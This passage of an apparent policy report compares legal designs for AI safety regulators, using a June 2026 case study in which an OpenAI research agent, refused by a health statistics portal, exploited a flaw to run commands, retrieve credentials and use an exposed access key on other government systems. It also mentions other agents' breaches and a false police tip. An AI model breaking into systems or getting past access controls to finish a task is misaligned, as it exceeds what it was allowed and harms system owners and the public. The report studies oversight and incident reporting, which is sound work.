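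Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Its work on bias did change, but its work on the most extreme risks has largely stayed the same. Its directors warned the prime minister in November 2026 about models that might escape human control, even though the institute's name suggests a focus on spies and criminals.

Critics objected to the change for different reasons. Jackson saw it as a retreat from addressing social harms and an attempt by the government to court technology investors. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate military uses of AI. But she worried that superficial testing in the name of security would clear these systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships.

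In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk. Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation and censorship. The centre's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and defending American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

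Testing continued, and so did the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Obernolte, who wants to put the centre into law, said it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. The clearest losses had come earlier. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST, the parent agency, had sent outside researchers a revised cooperation agreement. According to the report, the new version no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and it asked researchers to reduce "ideological bias". NIST could make these changes without asking Congress. One researcher feared they would let models that discriminate against users go unchecked.

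A statute could have made either government ask the legislature before removing a function, though it would not have prevented a change of name. Obernolte wants legislation to provide continuity, because he thinks it unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". But a statute can also make a narrow remit permanent. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports the legislation and wants the centre to concentrate on standards, which NIST has long been good at. If Congress wrote only standards work into law, a later administration that wanted more model testing might not have the powers it needed.

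### Duties before powers

An act can pass long before anybody can enforce it. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models had to meet their obligations from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The year in between gave the AI Office time to explain the code of practice and hire staff. Most large developers signed the code, but Meta refused in July 2025. For the next 12 months, the Commission could not use the Act to demand documents from Meta, evaluate its models or fine it. Penalties generally do not apply retroactively, so a company that broke the rules that year and stopped before August 2026 will probably never be penalised for it.

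The SAFE AI Act draft would have a longer gap. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, they would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before a new presidential term. At the five-month doubling rate that Britain's AI minister gave for cyber tasks, models could by then handle tasks about 12 times as long as when the bill passed (3.6 doublings). Nobody knows whether the trend will hold, but even at half that speed, the first rules would look outdated by the time they applied.

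### Shortening the gap

Emergency powers from the first day are the simplest remedy, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs presents them as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". But the Secretary would have to know about the danger, and if the government's evaluators arrive only after 18 months, the early warnings will come from victims, journalists or the developer itself. An order to stop a model also assumes that the developer can stop it. According to Random Lengths News, the experts advising California's governor addressed this problem by proposing that companies develop verified shutdown procedures alongside the state's power to order a shutdown.

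Emergency powers should therefore take effect at the same time as a duty to report incidents, a right to demand documents and a duty to maintain a working means of shutdown. A small office can administer all of these before it has written any technical standards.

Phasing in duties allows time for the slower work. American states have arrived at a sequence without planning it together. Tam explains in *United States* that California's reporting rules for large developers took effect in January 2026, New York's law follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Reporting can come first because a company can do it alone, whereas an audit needs auditors and a standard to audit against. California's governor has also ordered agencies to speed up the implementation of two laws he had already signed, one on private assessors and another that creates a register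 of AI auditors. Governments can often save months by speeding up implementation, without returning to the legislature.

When duties are introduced in stages, a duty that begins only once the government declares itself ready may never begin, so the act should also set a final date. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up compulsory testing in the Energy Department within 90 days and have the department plan a permanent system afterwards (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Ninety days is enough time to start testing with staff borrowed from the department's laboratories, but probably not enough to test every new model well.

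Provisional rules fill the gap between an emergency order and a finished standard. In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue interim final rules on security at high-risk chemical plants. Such rules bind companies before the agency has finished the usual rounds of comment and revision. The department published its rules in April 2007. An AI body could issue provisional minimum rules on securing models and testing them in isolation, provided that the rules lapse after a year unless the body has consulted on permanent ones. Provisional rules will contain mistakes, and companies will pay to comply with some requirements that the body later drops.

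Liability does not depend on setting up a new body, because the courts already exist. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm would give a developer's other obligations consequences, but that turning this principle into a workable standard is the hardest part. Until the statutory body is set up, liability would provide compensation for victims and give developers a reason to be careful, but it offers little protection against a catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns.

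A drafter could combine the remedies in this order:

| Time after the act passes | What starts |
|---|---|
| First day | Emergency halts, incident reports, demands for documents |
| 60 days | Developers must be able to shut down their models; access for testers begins |
| Six months | Provisional rules on security and testing |
| 12 months | Published safety frameworks, checked by the body |
| 18 months at the latest | Permanent rules and independent audits |

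### Review and expiry clauses

A review clause requires someone to examine the act after a set time. An expiry clause ends the act, or part of it, unless the legislature votes to keep it. Legislators unsure about AI often like expiry clauses because they force a second debate. The June 2026 discussion draft would have ended CAISI's authorities three years after enactment, according to Roll Call. If the centre spent 18 months hiring people and preparing its methods, half of that time would be gone. The expiry date might also discourage testers from leaving secure jobs to join the centre, and encourage developers to fight requests until its authorities expired.

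An expiry clause can end a regulator that almost everybody supports, as happened with the chemical-plant programme. Its original authority was also temporary, and Congress extended it repeatedly. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate. The authority ran out days later, and federal inspectors could no longer enforce security standards at thousands of plants.

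Expiry dates suit a safety body's individual powers better than the body itself. An emergency order or provisional rule should end on a fixed date, but the body should continue unless the legislature repeals it. People outside both the body and its parent department should review it after two years and then every three years, and ministers should have to respond to each review within 90 days. If legislators insist on an expiry date for the whole act, they can at least keep it in force for another year when they have not voted in time. Confidentiality duties must survive in any case, because the files would still contain developers' secrets.

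### Early signs of failure

A review after two years may come too late for a body that never began to work properly. Four warning signs appear earlier, and a legislative committee or audit office can check each one without understanding how a model works. The limits in the table are suggestions.

| Sign | When to investigate | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No permanent head | Six months after opening | Security clearance or a confirmation vote is slow |
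| Missed rule-making deadline | 90 days late | The body is answering serious comments |
| Unspent budget | More than a fifth left at the end of the second year | The legislature approved the money late |
| Developer refuses access | The first refusal, or a release before agreed tests finish | Another country's institute has just run the same tests |

The EU AI Office's safety unit would have failed the first check because it went about 18 months without a permanent head. An unspent budget needs particular care because in a new safety body it more often means slow hiring than too much money. Finance ministries tend to treat it as proof of too much money, and a cut would slow hiring further.

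A refusal of access is the most serious sign and the easiest to hide, because neither the developer nor an embarrassed evaluator has much reason to announce it. The act should require the body to report each refusal to the responsible committee within a week and publish the number of refusals every quarter. An interim unit can do the same now. It cannot compel a developer to give it access to a model, but it can show legislators how often developers refuse while they decide whether to give it that power.

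## Testing three designs against one incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not find out until September. Many of the officials' emails and messages about it are now public. They show who knew what on which day, so it is possible to work out how safety bodies with different legal forms would have handled the same events.

### From the breach to the announcement

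OpenAI was training an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The company gave its models research questions to answer from published statistics. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up totals from Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found that the server would run commands sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote a small test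 file.

The direct harm was small. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated data, with no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. The dates below come mainly from documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises these documents, which run to almost 100 pages.

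- **19 June**, between about 4 and 5 am in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States): the agent enters the portal.
- **12 August** at the latest: OpenAI's security team records the breach, during a review that the company began after the Hugging Face attack.
- **10 September**, 2.42 am: OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws.
- **11 September**, 2.12 pm: staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, find the email in a daily check of the inbox.
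- **15 September**: Services Australia confirms the flaw and informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that handles cybersecurity.
- **19 September**: the news reaches the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute.
- **24 September**: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach.

The usual figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, and at least 29 passed afterwards. The country's own AI specialists then waited another nine days.

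The first accounts were also incomplete. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and IT-Online reported that, according to this statement, the model had retrieved credentials. Marles had said that the agents' visits to three other government sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but officials had no means of checking its account against its logs.

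### What the two inquiries recommended

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review by several agencies. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. One is to consider making it compulsory to report, by a deadline, cyber incidents caused by agents and "misaligned" behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Recommendation 4 is to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, according to Piper Alderman. The review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

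It is unsettled whether OpenAI broke existing law. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* calls it unclear, while HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. The federal police never investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, told reporters that governments should consider enforcing their laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones.

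Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence sent the prime minister early advice on 12 October and published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, at the end of November. Its 46 recommendations extend to copyright and data centres' electricity supply. For frontier developers, the committee wants active monitoring of risks, clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and independent evaluation and auditing. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that the committee's October letter proposed having evaluators inside the companies report risks and incidents to the government. Piper Alderman explains that laboratories training models abroad could meet the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes.

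The committee also wants a standing parliamentary committee on AI. The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*, from another inquiry, had already proposed a joint committee with a statutory basis.

In October the committee wanted to limit the use of information that companies disclose voluntarily. The final report instead limits the use of information they are required to report, which makes more sense once reporting is compulsory. The exception for evidence that regulators find independently could still cause disputes. If a regulator reads a report, demands the logs it mentions and fines the developer based on them, the developer will argue that the evidence came from its own report. An act should settle this in advance, for example by protecting the text of the report but not the logs, which the regulator could have demanded anyway.

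### What a 72-hour deadline changes

To compare the designs fairly, they need the same starting conditions.

- A developer must report within 72 hours of discovering that its model has entered an outside system without permission. The FRONTIER Act uses the same period; Australia has not yet chosen one.
- Discovery happens on 12 August, and the developer obeys.
- Someone reads incoming reports every day. The deadline would have fallen on Saturday 15 August.
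- Whoever receives the report must tell the affected agency, the Signals Directorate and the country's AI testers within a day, and the law permits this.
- The unit in a ministry has no powers over developers. The protected division and the separate statutory body have identical powers to demand logs, test any model, and order corrections or halts.

Under all three designs, the report arrives 57 days after the breach instead of 83. Services Australia hears by 16 August, 25 days earlier than it did, and the AI testers hear 34 days earlier. The earlier warning would have been useful because anyone who found the flaw in the portal could have exploited it. According to HeadTopics, home affairs minister Tony Burke said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, even 72 hours is slow. The developer should warn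 the system's owner at once and send the full report to the safety body afterwards.

The deadline does not shorten the 54 days before discovery. It could even lengthen them, since a company that doesn't check its training runs won't discover anything to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Other developers have been slow too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, reports that a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

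A monitoring duty would address the period before discovery. If the law had required developers to review all unusual outside connections within seven days, and the review had caught this one, OpenAI would have known by 26 June and reported by 29 June, ten days after the breach. But nobody can read billions of runs, so a developer would rely on software to pick out the suspicious ones, and the software might not have flagged a request to a statistics portal as an attack.

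Evaluators with access could test that software. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, the research group METR, will examine monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). An evaluator with such access could have planted a harmless break-in among the June runs and measured how long OpenAI took to notice. The agreements are voluntary, though, and may not cover the runs that matter.

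The break-in might also have left traces in government systems. Albanese said the investigation would examine why those systems had failed to detect it. Better monitoring of an old portal is a job for Services Australia and the Signals Directorate, whatever legal form the AI safety body takes.

### The same report in three offices

**A unit in a ministry.** The report reaches the ministry on 15 August, and the unit's specialists recognise its importance. They ask OpenAI for the logs, and the company decides what to send. It might well have cooperated, since it offered "supporting evidence" in September. But if its summary leaves out the stolen credentials, the unit cannot demand the records. The unit can test the model only with the company's agreement, which may be hard to get for an experimental model that the company never planned to release. Nobody can order a correction or a halt, though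 the minister can telephone the company's chief executive, as Albanese did. The ministry tells the other agencies, and the minister decides what to publish and can overrule the unit on anything.

**A protected division of a digital regulator.** The report arrives at an office that also handles complaints about platforms and data breaches. Since it mentions no patient records, a junior official might put it in the wrong queue. Something similar happened at Services Australia, where staff triaged an email about a "security vulnerability" and took until the following Tuesday to confirm the flaw. The act should therefore require reports about frontier models to go directly to the division. The division can then demand the logs and find the credentials within days. It can test the model with its own staff or borrowed specialists. A committee protected by statute decides whether to order a halt,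 and only a court can reverse the order. The host regulator cannot change the committee's decision, but it can move the investigators to another case.

In **a separate statutory body**, specialists receive the report directly, the head signs the demand for logs, and the body's own testers examine the model. The head can halt the model at once, though the board must confirm the order, and a developer has to go to court to overturn it. The body publishes its own findings. Working with other agencies is harder, because the data-protection and platform experts work in other buildings. The duty to inform those agencies within a day only partly solves this, by making sure they learn of the incident.

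A halt would probably have been excessive, because the harm was minor and the breach was eight weeks old. An order to correct the fault would have fitted better, such as one banning internet access for models without full safeguards unless staff can watch and interrupt them. OpenAI has since made a similar change voluntarily. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee in October that new monitoring lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly. With the power to issue such an order, either regulator could have required the change in August and tested whether it worked.

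When the minister cooperates and the developer is within reach, the division and the separate body therefore perform about equally well, and the unit clearly performs worst.

### A developer with no local office

OpenAI has a presence in Australia. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show it preparing to announce an office in New South Wales in August 2025. Suppose instead that the developer has no staff, property or bank account in the country.

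The unit loses little, since it had no powers. It can still use its contacts and ask the British or American institute to put questions to the developer. The other two designs lose much more. Under either one, the body can demand logs from the developer in San Francisco and fine it if it doesn't respond, but may struggle to collect the fine.

The division now moves into first place. A general digital regulator may already supervise the app stores and telecommunications companies through which Australians reach the model, so it has local companies to which it can issue an order. It probably also has lawyers who have pursued foreign platforms. A new AI body would have to develop both the supervisory relationships and the legal experience. The unit comes closer to the other two designs but stays last.

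Parliament could reverse most of this by requiring every frontier developer that offers a model in Australia to appoint a local representative and deposit a financial guarantee. Any of the three designs could include that rule.

The government's plan covers frontier companies that wish to operate in Australia, according to Piper Alderman, so it would not reach a developer that offers nothing there. The model that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale anywhere, and a laboratory with no Australian customers could cause the same breach without having to report it to anyone. Parliament could extend the reporting duty to any developer whose model enters an Australian system, but enforcing it would depend on authorities in the developer's home country. California has shown that it is willing to act. Its attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack and at least 80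 other incidents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*).

### A minister who wants it kept quiet

Albanese announced the breach five days after his office heard about it. His government had reason to be embarrassed, because its portal was out of date, its systems had not detected the intrusion, and nobody had read OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours. The tabled messages show government staff worrying that the company might disclose the breach before they were ready. Another minister could repair the portal without telling the public about the breach.

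With a unit, the minister's decision to stay silent is final unless the developer, a leaker or parliament makes the incident public. Parliament can ask only if someone there already suspects an incident. The senator who obtained the September emails knew what to ask for because Albanese had announced the breach.

The division can publish if the act makes publication its own decision. The minister can still apply pressure, because the host regulator needs ministerial support for its budget and other work. The regulator's board may suggest that the division wait for the annual report. A separate body has no host to placate, although it too needs money. The separate body ranks first here, the division second and the unit a distant third.

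A national-security exception could prevent even the separate body from reporting publicly. Albanese suggested security reasons for withholding the full rapid review. Marles nevertheless said the review makes clear how good the country's cyber protections are, a claim outsiders cannot check. Australia has a statutory board, the Cyber Incident Review Board, for reviews that don't assign blame (Tony Burke, *Cyber Incident Review Board Established*). But the prime minister's own department led the review of this incident, which government systems had missed.

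A standing parliamentary committee would help under all three designs, provided it received a confidential copy of each incident report when the minister did. Its members could then question a decision to stay silent.

### Legal form and legal powers

The table uses the assumptions above. The rankings are judgements, and the final column shows what would have to change to remove a difference.

| Question | Unit in a ministry | Protected division | Separate statutory body | Source of the difference |
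|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long after the breach does the report arrive? | 57 days | 57 days | 57 days | None; the duty is the same |
| Who receives it? | Ministry | Host regulator, then the division | The body | Form, but the act can send reports straight to the specialists |
| Who can demand logs? | Nobody | Division | The body | Powers |
| Who can test the model? | Unit, if the developer agrees | Division | The body | Powers |
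| Who can order a halt? | Nobody | Protected committee | Head, then board | Powers |
| Who tells other agencies? | Ministry | Division | The body | None in law; cooperation is easier inside a ministry or large regulator |
| Who publishes? | Minister | Division | The body | Mostly form |
| Who can overrule its decisions? | Minister | Court; the host controls staff | Court | Form |
| Rank under the basic assumptions | 3 | 1 (tied) | 1 (tied) | Mostly powers |
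| Rank if the developer has no local office | 3, but closer | 1 | 2 | Existing reach over local companies |
| Rank if the minister wants silence | 3, far behind | 2 | 1 | Form |

If parliament changed the first design by giving the minister the power to demand logs, test models and order halts, and the unit exercised that power, the unit could do almost everything in August that the other two could. It would find the missing credentials just as quickly. But the minister could still stop the inquiry or keep the result private, and only a different form or a protected official inside the ministry would prevent that.

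Even a separate statutory body would have had to accept OpenAI's first email as it stood if it had no right to logs. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that testified to the Australian inquiry, acknowledged that notification is currently at their discretion and said they would welcome a legal duty. They should therefore put up little resistance to a reporting duty. Monitoring duties and access for evaluators will probably be harder to negotiate, because they cost developers more and expose more of their work. But only these measures could have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI itself did not know about the incident.
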